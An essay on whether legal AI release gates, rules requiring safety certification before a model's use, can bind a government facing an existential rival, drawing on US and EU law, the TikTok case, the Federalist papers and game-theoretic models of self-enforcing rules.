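# Can a Legal AI Release Gate Bind a State That Fears for Its Survival?

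## What a release gate is and how a state can get past one

A release gate is a legal rule that forbids releasing or using an artificial intelligence (AI) model until it passes a stated safety check. Regulators already require such checks for new medicines and passenger aircraft. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have argued over whether the most capable AI models need a similar rule and how strict it should be.

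Most of that argument concerns companies. But governments want the same models for intelligence work, cyber operations and fighting, and they are likely to want them most urgently when a rival seems about to catch up. An existential rivalry is a contest in which a government believes that losing could destroy the state or end its independence. The definition depends on belief because a government acts on the danger it sees, whether or not the danger is real. One view is that a written limit fails in such a contest, as what James Madison called a "parchment barrier". Another is that a limit can hold if everyone can see a leader break it and the leader suffers consequences for doing so.

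### A gate in one sentence

Suppose a statute forbids anyone to release an AI model above a certain size until a public laboratory certifies that the model gives no usable help with attacks on power grids. The test takes 60 days. A company finishes a model in March, and in the same week the intelligence services report that a rival state is two months from having an equally strong model. The defence ministry asks to have the company's model immediately.

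The law is clear enough for the company, which must pay a fine if it releases early, but its effect on the ministry depends almost entirely on what its wording leaves open. Giving the armed forces a copy may not count as a "release". A minister may have the power to sign an exception, or to order delivery and promise the company that nobody will prosecute.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate in September 2025, has the same gaps. It would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could deploy one without taking part in a federal testing programme and giving the testers what they ask for. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill is weaker than the rule in the example because developers would have to take part in the testing but would not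 have to pass.

The bill contains no waiver clause and does not address the government's own use. "Deploy" means giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so an agency that trained a model and ran it in-house would seem to escape the ban. The ban might apply to a developer that supplied the Pentagon, but it covers deployment "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", and a government lawyer could argue that a classified military system is not for such use.

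### Companies and the state

A release gate binds companies directly, through fines and lawsuits, but it binds the state only if the state cannot exempt, order or excuse what the gate forbids, including its own military use. People often treat these as the same, but a law can be strict with developers and still leave the government unrestricted.

At least in the United States, the government does have the power to give companies orders. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing private industry, against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) analysed the statute in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*. The government usually uses it to get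 an existing product ahead of other customers. The statute also lets the president compel a company to accept a contract, and allocate goods and services on conditions the president sets, but these broader powers are largely untested. Rozenshtein thought the government's case was fairly strong if it wanted the existing model on new terms, and weaker if it wanted Anthropic to retrain the model, which looks more like demanding a new product.

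Anthropic's restrictions were contract terms it had chosen, not statutory requirements, so the episode does not show what happens when such an order conflicts with a legal gate. The regulations let companies refuse orders for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. It is unclear whether that would cover a finished but untested model, which the company has built but sells to nobody. If a gate statute did not mention the Defense Production Act, courts would have to decide which law prevails, but the government might not need to wait for a ruling. As Rozenshtein observed, Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone was credible enough to change the company's behaviour.

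A state can also protect a company from penalties for obeying its order. Under *Liability for compliance with invalid regulations*, a section of the same act published on GovInfo, nobody owes damages or penalties for what they did to comply with an order under the act, even if the order turns out to be invalid. On its face, that protection would cover a gate's daily fine, so a company would have much less reason to refuse the order.

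### Five ways past

In the example of the 60-day test, the defence ministry could get the model early in five ways:

- A built-in exemption: the statute never covered military use, so the ministry takes the model in March and breaks no rule.
- A lawful waiver: a minister signs an exception for this model, under a clause that permits it.
- Repeal or amendment: the legislature abolishes the test, or cuts it to five days.
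- Reinterpretation: government lawyers conclude that "release" does not include a transfer to the armed forces.
- Secret breach: the ministry runs the model on a classified network and tells no one.

The European Union's AI Act, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of entity doing the work, including private contractors as well as armies. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars, negotiators settled this wording in the final stages of the talks. An exemption draws the least attention of any way past a gate, because no official has to sign anything and nobody has to defend the decision on a set date.

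A waiver is a lawful decision to set a rule aside in a particular case. Article 46 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act provides one for civilian "high-risk" systems, which normally must undergo a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that they meet the Act's requirements. A national authority may temporarily allow a system onto the market before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. The authority must tell the European Commission and the other member states, who have 15 days to object, and the Commission can have the permission withdrawn. In urgent cases, police and civil protection bodies may use the system first and request permission during or after use. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and discard the results. The authority can waive only the completion of the procedure, because it must still conclude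 that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements.

Waivers are much easier to get where the rule is only a department's own policy. In a January 2026 strategy memo, the Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now also calls itself, listed testing, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to fielding AI. It set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports a speech in which Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". The board could waive a release gate that existed only as Pentagon policy, but not one set by statute.

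A rule that rests on one person's signature is just as easy to repeal. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required AI companies to report on training and safety tests. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). (Trump's own Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary review but no licensing.) Statutes take longer to change, but legislatures change them even without a war. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act before all of the Act's rules had begun to apply, citing late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected". It narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps decide which systems count as high-risk, but also tightened the law by adding bans on AI that generates sexual images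 of people without their consent. A law can also lapse, as the testing programme in the U.S. Senate bill would after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The clearest recent case of reinterpretation involves TikTok. A US law required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it. In the Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025), a set of letters sent that April to Apple, Google and other firms, Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote that the act was "properly read not to infringe upon" the president's core national security and foreign affairs powers. She told the companies that they had committed no violation, and told Apple and Google that the department was "irrevocably relinquishing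 any claims" against them.

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, argued that the reading fails because lawyers may choose an interpretation that avoids a constitutional conflict only where a statute is ambiguous, and this one was clear. Congress also has its own constitutional power over foreign commerce. On the department's logic, he warned, a president could also ignore sanctions, trade or immigration laws, and an AI gate that touches on national security would be an obvious addition. He also doubted that the promises would bind a later administration, which leaves the companies with some risk.

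A breach means setting a rule aside without lawful authority, openly or in secret. If Rozenshtein is right, the TikTok letters were an open breach defended with a legal argument. In practice, whether an act counts as reinterpretation or breach often depends on which lawyers one believes. Secret breaches are harder to illustrate because successful ones leave no public record. They are easier with AI than with many older forms of cheating, because a model is a set of files, and running it on a closed government network produces nothing like a test explosion that outsiders could detect.

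### Where the pressure goes

A government that badly wants a model and can't get it one way will try others. The TikTok law shows how this happens. It allowed the president a single 90-day extension, but only if he certified to Congress that a sale was under way. No sale was under way, so the certificate would have been false. *The TikTok ban that wasn't*, published by Brookings, describes how the president instead did something easier and repeatedly promised not to enforce the law.

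TikTok is a single case and an imperfect match, because no one thought the survival of the United States depended on it, and critics suspected motives other than foreign policy. No one can know whether a wider waiver clause would have kept the president within the law or just given him the same result more easily. Still, drafters of AI gates have to worry about the same sequence. A ban on waivers doesn't reduce a government's demand for the model. Officials may instead turn to the legislature, which would at least debate the matter in public, or to government lawyers and classified networks, where hardly anyone would see the decision.

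Drafters can therefore take different approaches to waiver. They can try to make it impossible by writing a gate that expressly covers the state and has no exception. They can make it slow by requiring a waiting period or the consent of several bodies. The U.S. Senate bill does this for changes to its own scope. The energy secretary may propose a new definition of the models it covers, but the change takes effect only after Congress enacts a joint resolution. Or drafters can make waiver public and politically risky by letting a leader act the same day but requiring the leader to sign the decision, give reasons and answer for it.

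These aims overlap. A six-month procedure amounts to a prohibition when the rival is two months away. The TikTok certificate worked as a ban, though it looked like a condition, because the president could not truthfully certify what it required. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act combines fast action with notice and a right to object. The notice goes to the Commission and other governments and excludes sensitive police data, and there is no duty to tell the public.

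### What counts as binding

A gate binds a government if it moves the government's behaviour in the intended direction, even partly. It has bound the defence ministry to some degree if the ministry waits the full 60 days, takes the model after 20 days with the most important tests done, or uses it to translate intercepted messages but keeps it away from weapons until the certificate arrives. If the ministry takes the model in March and files a form letter, the gate has had no effect. If the ministry hides the fact that it took the model, the gate has changed its behaviour for the worse, which does not count as binding either.

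Nearly every law would fail a stricter test that treated any waiver as proof that the rule is worthless. The looser test is harder to apply because it compares what a government did with what it would have done without the rule, which nobody observes. If a state kept a ban on a weapon it never wanted, that is little evidence that the ban constrained it, whereas a rule that a state waived only after months of argument, and only for part of what it had planned, may have constrained it a good deal. In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the law professor Daryl Levinson identified the most important cases by asking why a popular president would respect limits on a war that the president and most of the country believe to be vital.

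Emergency powers usually assume that the emergency will end. Ordinary rules return after a flood, and the EU's waiver lasts only while the missing assessment is under way. The Department of War's memo, by contrast, describes military AI as "a race for the foreseeable future". It tells officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and calls for the newest models to be in use within 30 days of their public release. Those instructions in effect treat every new model as an emergency, so a clause meant for rare cases could be renewed until it covered every model.

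The Defense Production Act is a warning that emergency powers can outlast the emergency they were created for. Congress passed it for the Korean War and has extended it many times since. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that in October 2026 the Trump administration was turning to it to raise petrol and diesel output.

A long rivalry also helps a gate in some ways, because courts and legislatures have time to act, and a leader who breaks the rule this year will need companies, allies and voters again next year. Delay may also do less harm than it seems. If every model waits 60 days for its test while work on the next one continues, the state stays 60 days behind where it could have been, and the gap does not grow with each model. That loss is serious if the rival is 50 days behind but tolerable if the rival is a year behind. The delays can add up, however, if developers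 need the waiting model to build its successor. A gate that forbids only outside release would avoid much of that problem, but it would let the company use the model internally before testing was finished.

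## The argument that written limits fail when survival is at stake

In 1787 and 1788, Americans deciding whether to adopt the new Constitution argued over its lack of a ban on keeping an army in peacetime. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison defended the omission in the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays written to win over New York. Like a release gate, the ban would have stopped the state from preparing a means of defence until a condition was met, in this case actual war. Their argument against it is still the core of the argument that written limits fail in danger.

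Madison's phrase "parchment barriers", from *The Federalist 48* (1788), originally referred to written limits on legislatures that took over the work of governors and judges. Part of his evidence came from Pennsylvania, where an official council had reviewed in 1783 and 1784 whether the state was following its constitution. The legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, although the constitution required it, and had done so "without any apparent necessity". The executive had broken rules too, but a large share of its breaches came from the needs of the war with Britain.

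Madison applied the phrase to popular majorities in a letter to Thomas Jefferson of 17 October 1788. He also wrote that if a rebellion alarmed both the people and the government, "no written prohibitions on earth" would stop them from suspending habeas corpus, the right to have a court review one's detention.

Put together from these texts and their modern successors, the argument has five premises:

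1. Nobody can foresee every danger to a state or the means it will need.
2. A law at home does not restrain foreign rivals, and what a state needs for its defence depends on what they do.
3. A government that believes its survival is at stake will set a written limit aside.
4. Nobody inside the state will stop it.
5. Each breach makes later breaches easier, including those that no danger excuses.

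If all five are true, a limit on defence fails when it matters most and damages other laws as it fails, so legislators would do better not to write one.

### 1. Nobody can foresee every danger

Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 23* (1787) that "the circumstances that endanger the safety of nations are infinite," and concluded that no "constitutional shackles" should restrict the power to meet them. His premise is that future dangers are unpredictable, so it holds whether or not a threat exists today. It is a strong argument against rules that fix in advance what a government may never do, but a much weaker one against rules about who decides, which Hamilton did not oppose. In *The Federalist 26* (1787) he praised the English settlement after the revolution of 1688. James II had kept 30,000 soldiers on his own authority, and the new Bill of Rights outlawed a peacetime army unless Parliament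 consented, but it did not limit the size of the army Parliament could approve.

Carl Schmitt, a German legal theorist who joined the Nazi Party in 1933, took the premise much further. In *Political Theology* (1922), he wrote, "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that legal rules presuppose normal conditions, and that no rule can define in advance when those conditions have ended or what someone must do then. At most, a constitution can specify who will act. On this view, a waiver clause that lists permitted grounds would restrain nobody, because whoever invokes it also decides whether the grounds exist.

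Even if no statute can list every emergency, it doesn't follow that written limits fail when survival is at stake. A statute can still require one body to ask for a waiver and another to grant it. Lawmakers can also describe today the emergency most likely to put pressure on a release gate, in which a rival is about to field a stronger model.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who borrow from Schmitt, find similar exceptions inside ordinary American law. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and take comments on it, but they may skip this for "good cause", and courts frequently accept their reasons. A critic in the Claremont Review of Books replied that such vague standards help judges more than presidents, since judges can tighten or relax their scrutiny as they like. The reply is a good one where a judge hears the case, but it is hard to see who would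 sue if a defence ministry quietly put an untested model on a classified network.

### 2. A law at home does not restrain rivals

Madison wrote in *The Federalist 41* (1788) that "it is in vain to oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation." He asked how a country could sensibly limit its own defences when it could not limit anyone else's power to attack. He gave the example of Charles VII of France, who introduced a standing army in the fifteenth century, after which the rest of Europe had to copy him or submit.

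This premise justifies breaking a limit only if the threat is real, because a government that overestimates its rival gives up the limit and gets nothing for it. To predict that governments will break limits, though, it is enough that they believe the threat is real. Madison thought that even this belief depended on circumstances. He noted that Britain's rulers had never managed to talk the public into a large peacetime army, because everyone could see that an island with a strong navy didn't need one. By the same reasoning, a gate is more likely to hold in a country with a comfortable lead in AI than in one that is barely ahead.

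Madison also allowed for an exception, writing that a constitution might prudently restrain its own government if it could restrain every other nation as well. His objection largely does not apply to a limit that rivals accept together and can verify.

The premise also assumes that the limit makes the state weaker. A ban on armies plainly would, but it is less clear that a safety test would, since deploying a model that leaks a ministry's plans or fails in combat doesn't make the country safer. Testing delays deployment, but the results are worth having, so a frightened but sensible government might shorten the test rather than skip it.

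### 3. A frightened government will set the limit aside

Hamilton supports this argument in *The Federalist 25* (1787) mainly with three cases. Pennsylvania's bill of rights said that standing armies "ought not to be kept up" in peacetime, yet the state decided to raise troops because of disorders in one or two counties. Massachusetts, facing an armed uprising, Shays's Rebellion, raised troops without waiting for the consent of Congress, which the Articles of Confederation required. Sparta had a rule that nobody could be admiral twice. After a heavy defeat at sea, Sparta's allies demanded the return of Lysander, a former admiral, so the Spartans gave him the command and called him vice-admiral.

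These cases don't fit the claim very well. Hamilton himself described Pennsylvania as being in "profound peace", so its survival was hardly in question, and he conceded in his next essay that "ought not" sounded more like a caution than a prohibition. Sparta was in serious trouble, but it had other officers, and it evaded its rule by reinterpreting it to please its allies. If anything, the two cases suggest that governments drop limits for much less than survival, which makes written limits look less reliable but doesn't single out existential danger as the cause.

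Massachusetts is the best example of real alarm. Hamilton wrote in December 1787 that the state "still keeps a corps in pay". According to the essay's modern editors, however, the governor had discharged all the troops in the two affected counties by mid-September. In those counties, at least, the emergency force did not long outlast the emergency. Hamilton also picked only cases in which the rule gave way, so they don't show how often governments break limits.

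He was more convincing about false alarms. If the Constitution allowed an army only while danger lasted, he asked, "Who shall judge of the continuance of the danger?" It would have to be the national government, and leaders who wanted an army for their own purposes could easily "fabricate pretences", even by provoking a foreign power and then appeasing it with concessions. The equivalent for an AI gate is a pretextual waiver, one justified by an emergency that is not the real reason for it.

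A leader who sees or claims a threat can therefore set a limit aside even when the threat isn't real. A gate that bans all waivers invites a breach when the danger is real. A duty to show the intelligence to someone outside the ministry would do little harm in that case and might expose some of the false alarms.

### 4. Nobody inside the state will stop it

Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a ruler who can repeal a law isn't bound by it. *Parchment and Politics* observes that pointing to the courts does not answer him, because that leaves unexplained why people with guns obey judges. Madison's letter extended the problem to republics. He thought a charter of rights could unite the people against a king, but in a republic the majority already holds power, so when it is frightened there is no stronger force to appeal to.

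This premise requires the public to believe in the threat, and it may not. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2007) points out that voters can't easily tell an honest president from a dishonest one who says the same things, so they often withhold powers they would have liked to grant. Harry Truman could not simply show Americans that the Soviet Union was dangerous. He played up the ideological threat, and he gave up some freedom of action to make an ally of Arthur Vandenberg, a powerful Republican senator and former isolationist. Franklin Roosevelt put Republicans in charge of the army and navy departments, where they could have blown the whistle on him. Neither president was obeying a legal limit, and both largely got the policies they wanted, but they had to accept political constraints to get them.

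Posner and Vermeule's later book, *The Executive Unbound* (2010), is the best-known modern version of the sceptical case. Huq (2012), in *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, summarises its thesis: neither law nor the separation of powers does much to restrain a president, because Congress and the courts react too slowly, and in a crisis the president governs almost alone. But the book also holds that public opinion and elections restrain presidents even then. As Samples noted in the review *After The Rule Of Law*, their president is not really unbound. On their view, a leader who overrides an AI gate may well suffer for it at the polls, but the statute itself is unlikely to make much difference.

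Huq thinks the statute does make a difference, because law and politics work together. In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, the heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve told congressional leaders that the Fed had reached the limits of its legal authority. The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, went down on one knee to ask the Speaker of the House for legislation. If law were irrelevant in a crisis, he would not have needed to ask. But Congress did give him new powers, so the episode shows that law slowed the executive and made it bargain, not that Congress would have kept refusing. Huq also cites the spending bans Congress used to block Barack Obama's plan to empty the prison at Guantánamo Bay. But Congress was stopping a president from relaxing a security measure, which is much easier in a frightened country than stopping him from adopting one.

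Law may also constrain the executive from within, before any opponent gets involved. In *Presidential Power, Historical Practice, and Legal Constraint*, Bradley and Morrison (2013) suggest that officials may have absorbed the law as a standard for their own conduct, may fear sanctions from outside, and may know that they will have to defend the decision in legal terms. In 2011 Obama kept up military operations in Libya beyond the War Powers Resolution's 60-day statutory limit on using force without approval from Congress. His administration published a legal defence even though no court was likely to rule on the matter. Bradley and Morrison find that hard to explain if law played no part.

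Libya is still weak support for a gate. The administration had to argue its case in public, but the operation continued past the deadline, and American survival was not at stake. Bradley and Morrison do not claim that law restrains presidents enough. They also report that, after government lawyers wrote memos approving torture during the war on terror, some scholars came to doubt that such lawyers impose real limits.

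Richard Pildes, another law professor, replied to Posner and Vermeule that even a president who feels no duty to obey the law and only weighs costs against benefits would comply with it much more often than they suggest. Chafetz, in *The Political Animal and the Ethics of Constitutional Commitment*, thinks such calculations leave out the people who accept limits because they feel morally obliged to be ruled by the community's judgment of the public good. That sense of obligation could make an official refuse an unlawful order to hand over a model. In a contest for survival, it could also make the official obey, if they believe that the community would want the model used.

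### 5. Each breach makes the next one easier

Hamilton warned politicians against placing "restrictions, that cannot be observed" on government. He argued that every breach of a fundamental law, even a necessary one, weakens respect for the constitution and sets a precedent for breaches with a poorer excuse, where the danger is only claimed or there is none. Madison agreed and called such restrictions "worse than in vain".

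This is a serious objection to a gate that nobody expects the state to respect. If the defence ministry ignores the 60-day test in March, companies may wonder in April why they should wait. But neither essay traces a case in which one emergency breach led to another, so the size of the effect is a guess. The premise also fits badly with the view that written limits are worthless, because a breach can weaken respect for the law only if people had some respect for it before. Madison makes the same point in his letter when he warns that limits broken repeatedly in extraordinary cases will lose "even their ordinary efficacy".

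In "Chaos and Rules" (2003), the law professor Oren Gross proposed an "extra-legal measures" model to contain the damage. Officials who face a grave danger may break the law if they think it necessary, but they must openly admit what they did. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or let the officials face the consequences. Officials should hesitate because they cannot be sure of approval. Admitting the breach also preserves the rule's meaning, whereas lawyers who stretch a rule to cover an emergency weaken it for ordinary times.

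Under Gross's proposal, a minister would take the untested AI model in March, say publicly that the law forbade it, and ask the legislature for forgiveness. The Justice Department did the reverse with the TikTok law when it told companies that they had not violated it. The proposal is difficult in practice because an official who can find a friendly legal opinion, or keep the decision secret, has little reason to confess. A frightened public may also forgive too readily, which brings back Madison's worry about majorities.

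### The limit that Hamilton and Madison supported

Despite all this, both men defended a written limit on the army: the Constitution forbids Congress to fund one for more than two years at a time. Hamilton argued that Congress would therefore have to debate at least once every two years whether to keep an army, and vote on it "in the face of their constituents". He expected the opposition party to attack the majority's plans, the state legislatures to keep watch, and voters to hear about any excess in time to act. He contrasted this with Pennsylvania's ban on peacetime armies, which "by aiming at too much is calculated to effect nothing".

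Although Madison had dismissed constitutional barriers to self-preservation, he relied on one to guard against a dangerous army. He called the two-year limit on army funding the best precaution after the Union itself. He even preferred it to Britain's custom of annual votes, because Parliament could drop its custom, while Congress could not extend its deadline.

Both men were campaigning for the draft, so they had reason to praise its clause and belittle the alternative. Their essays can't support the claim that law has no effect. *The Federalist 48* concludes only that a boundary on parchment "is not a sufficient guard", and the two-year rule was meant to strengthen that guard by forcing a public decision that opponents could use. On that reading, the sceptical argument is strong against a gate with no exceptions but much weaker against one that lets the government act and makes it answer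 for the decision.

However, Hamilton's mechanism depended on the warning that a growing army gave. A force large enough to threaten liberty took years to build, and he thought hiding one for any length of time would be "impracticable". An AI model on a closed government network would give voters and opposition politicians no such warning.

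## How a rule can enforce itself when breaking it is visible

Hamilton expected voters to notice a growing army and punish the politicians who allowed it, but he did not explain why any one voter would bother. Someone who resists a government alone usually suffers for it and achieves nothing. The political scientist Barry Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treated this as a problem of coordination among citizens. In his account, officials respect a limit when they expect enough citizens to react together to a breach. Such a rule is self-enforcing, meaning that officials keep it without an outside enforcer because they would lose more than they gained by breaking it.

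### A ruler and two groups

Weingast's game has a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first and can respect both groups, transgress against one, or transgress against both. Each group then decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to challenge the ruler or acquiesce. A group loses something by challenging, and the challenge succeeds only if both groups join in.

The economists Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, built a version of the game with simple numbers. A ruler who respects everyone gets 6, and each group gets 8. A robbed group loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 because half the loot is wasted. A ruler who robs only one group gives 1 of those 3 to the other group to buy its support. A group loses 1 by challenging the ruler, and a successful challenge leaves the ruler with nothing and each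 group with 7. The table gives the payoffs in the order ruler, A, B. Robbing only B works the same way as robbing only A, with the groups swapped.

| The ruler's choice | Both acquiesce | Only A challenges | Only B challenges | Both challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect both | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 7, 8 | 6, 8, 7 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob both | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 1, 2 | 12, 2, 1 | 0, 7, 7 |
| Rob only A | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 1, 9 | 8, 2, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

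Suppose the ruler robs both groups. If A expects B to acquiesce, A acquiesces too, because it gets 2 by acquiescing and 1 by challenging. If A expects B to challenge, A challenges too, because it gets 7 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing. B faces the same choice. "Everyone acquiesces" and "everyone challenges" are therefore both stable, because neither group gains by changing its choice alone. Which one happens depends on what each group expects the other to do.

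Robbing only A is harder to stop. B gets 9 by acquiescing and at most 8 by challenging, so if B cares only about its own payoff, it never helps A. A knows this and doesn't fight alone. If the players meet only once, the ruler always robs somebody.

Weingast's solution depends on the players meeting repeatedly. Each group defends the other as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever fails to defend the other, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both from then on. B can gain 2 by letting the ruler rob A today (9 instead of 7), but then loses 6 in every later round (2 instead of 8). With these numbers, B does better by defending A if it values the next round at more than a quarter of the present one. The ruler expects a united challenge and leaves both groups alone.

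Repetition doesn't guarantee this outcome. In another stable outcome, the ruler robs A in every round and nobody resists, because neither group expects the other to.

### What a written line adds

The two groups can defend each other only if they agree on what counts as a transgression. A tax that A considers robbery may look to B like A's fair share. A written rule can settle this by acting as a focal point, a publicly known line that lets many people recognise a violation and expect others to react to it. The line doesn't have to be the best possible. Weingast (2005) noted in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* that constitutions often come out of crises, with England's revolution of 1688 as a main example.

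"No use before the laboratory issues its certificate" is a line of this kind, but "no use before adequate testing" is not, because the ministry can run the model while everyone argues about what is adequate.

Weingast assumed that every citizen sees what the ruler does. The political scientist James Fearon (2006), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, dropped that assumption. In his model, a ruler divides a fixed sum among many citizens in each period and keeps the rest. Citizens lose something by protesting, and the ruler falls only if enough of them protest at once. When everyone sees the whole division, citizens can hold the ruler to a generous share, although they may also stay passive and get nothing. When each citizen sees only their own share, and small protests go unnoticed, they always get nothing. A cheated citizen cannot tell whether others also have a grievance or would join a protest.

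Elections help because everyone knows when the next one is due. If the ruler cancels it, all citizens learn of the violation at the same moment, and each knows that the others have too. In the published version, Fearon (2011) describes the calendar and the known rules together as this public signal. Citizens also learn from the results how many others are unhappy with the ruler, which none of them could find out alone.

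A gate could work similarly if the law made the government publish, on a fixed date, whether each model in official use had a certificate or a waiver. A missing entry would then be a signal. But governments can break rules gradually. In another version of the paper, Fearon warned that subtle or piecemeal electoral fraud may weaken the citizens' threat. Similarly, a ministry that skipped one test this year and two the next would never give its critics an obvious moment to object. Fearon's remedy is an organisation, such as an opposition party, that can look for violations and announce them, even if it sees them imperfectly.

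### What happened when people played the game

Cason and Mui had students at an American and an Australian university play the game for money, and compared the results with those of an earlier experiment of theirs. The instructions used neutral labels such as "Person 1", and after every round the players saw what everyone in their group had done. Even so, after 20 rounds of practice, leaders who faced new partners each time transgressed in 92.5% of rounds. When the same three people stayed together, with a one-in-eight chance after each round that the group would break up, leaders still transgressed in 87.9% of rounds. That fell to 53.2% when the two citizens in such groups could also tell each other privately, before acting, whether they meant to resist.

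Visible breaches and repeated play were not enough to protect the citizens, because leaders quickly learned to divide them. In the first ten rounds, the citizens jointly defeated 69% of attempts to rob both of them. After that, more than 95% of transgressions targeted only one. If the favoured citizen resisted, the leader often made that citizen the next victim, a tactic Weingast's analysis had left out. When Cason and Mui hid from leaders which citizen was which, favoured citizens resisted significantly more often.

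The favoured citizen's message mattered most. The two citizens resisted together less than 4% of the time when only the victim announced that they would resist, but roughly 50% to 70% of the time when both announced it, depending on how the rounds were organised.

If a government broke a release gate's rule, the favoured group would include the armed forces, the company that got the contract and every citizen who felt safer. Protests from the testing laboratory would probably achieve little unless some of these people joined in. Protesting would also risk retaliation, and the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic gives companies reason to worry about it. The experiment can't show whether a statute would have helped, since its players had no written rule and no foreign enemy.

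*Does the Threat of Overthrow Discipline the Elites* (2020), a laboratory study of a different game, found that the threat did not, on average, make high-status players share more wealth. They gave away too little to prevent their own overthrow. A leader may likewise underestimate the reaction to a breach, and the threat of punishment would then fail to deter it, even if the punishment later came.

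### Why powerful people keep to rules they dislike

Levinson considered the same problem from the perspective of the people in power. In *Parchment and Politics*, he argued that Madison's design works only if decision-makers' interests match the rule and the institutions that give them the power to decide are hard to overturn. He complained that Madison never explained what would make those institutions stable, and looked for an explanation in modern social science.

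The law professor Louis Michael Seidman summarised the resulting mechanisms in a 2012 review for the online legal scholarship journal Jotwell. Coordination works over time through reciprocity. For example, a Democratic president leaves office on schedule partly for fear that Republican presidents would otherwise extend their own terms. Institutions also create their own defenders. Guarantees of free speech allowed large media companies to grow, and those companies then had a stake in protecting free speech. People also get used to an arrangement and invest on the assumption that it will continue.

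A release gate could gain all these supports but would have few at first. Testing firms would want to keep their business, and developers that had paid for a test would resent a competitor that escaped one. An opposition party that expected to govern soon would have mixed motives, since a loose precedent might suit it later. Levinson also argued that rules about who decides, and how, may be easier to entrench than rules that fix an outcome. If so, a requirement that two named bodies approve early use is more likely to last than a flat ban.

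Seidman objected that Levinson's mechanisms work whether or not a constitution exists. He accepted that a written text can be a focal point, but said that old texts come to fit society poorly and that court decisions often take their place. His objection is strong against the idea that people follow old rules out of duty, but weaker against a new statute with a number and a date, because citizens would be unlikely to settle on a 60-day test without the statute. Yet an AI statute may become outdated much faster than a constitution, especially if it defines the models it covers by the computing power used to train them.

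### The five conditions under rivalry

Taken together, these theories require:

- a clear line, so that people agree on what counts as a breach
- a breach that people can see
- an injured group with the means to act
- an expectation among its possible allies that others will act too
- a future that the ruler and the citizens both want to protect

Even without a foreign enemy, these conditions are hard to meet. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, estimated that democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 had a half-life of only sixteen years. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judged that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Weingast, quoted on the economics site Econlib, wrote that "all successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics",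 but an existential rivalry raises those stakes.

A government's fear may weaken the line between following and breaking the rule least, because whether a laboratory has issued a certificate doesn't depend on how frightened the government is. Government lawyers can still dispute whether the ministry needed one.

Secrecy weakens enforcement even more. Citizens in Fearon's model at least know their own share, but if an AI model is on a classified network, only someone with access to secret information could raise the alarm, such as an inspector, an opposition legislator on an intelligence committee or a whistleblower. Without such a person, the theory gives no reason to expect restraint.

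It is also unclear who would feel injured. The robbed group in the game immediately loses three-quarters of what it had. Skipping a safety test exposes millions of people to a small extra risk, and most of them will never know whether it harmed them. Developers that waited for their own certificates have a clearer grievance and can afford lawyers, and legislators may resent a ministry that ignored them. Both groups are more likely to act than the public the test protects.

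A small extension of Cason and Mui's numbers illustrates how fear and thinly spread harm are especially damaging together. Suppose B values each round at 90% of the one before. Defending A is then worth 79 points to B over time, and standing by is worth 27. Now suppose B believes that stopping the breach could let a foreign rival destroy the country before the next round, while allowing the breach would remove that danger. B should still defend A unless the risk is above about 72%. But if B would lose only half a point in each later round by standing by, instead of 6, the threshold falls to about 3.5%. On these assumptions, a modest fear is enough to make people give up a rule whose benefits they barely notice, though they will defend one that protects them from ruin even when they are very afraid.

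Shared fear also changes what people expect of each other. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta 2013) models elections that serve only to show how popular the incumbent is. Citizens who know enough about one another's views can coordinate on mass protest or on supporting the incumbent. A public waiver could work the same way. If most people think the rival is about to win, the public debate will show objectors that few others agree with them.

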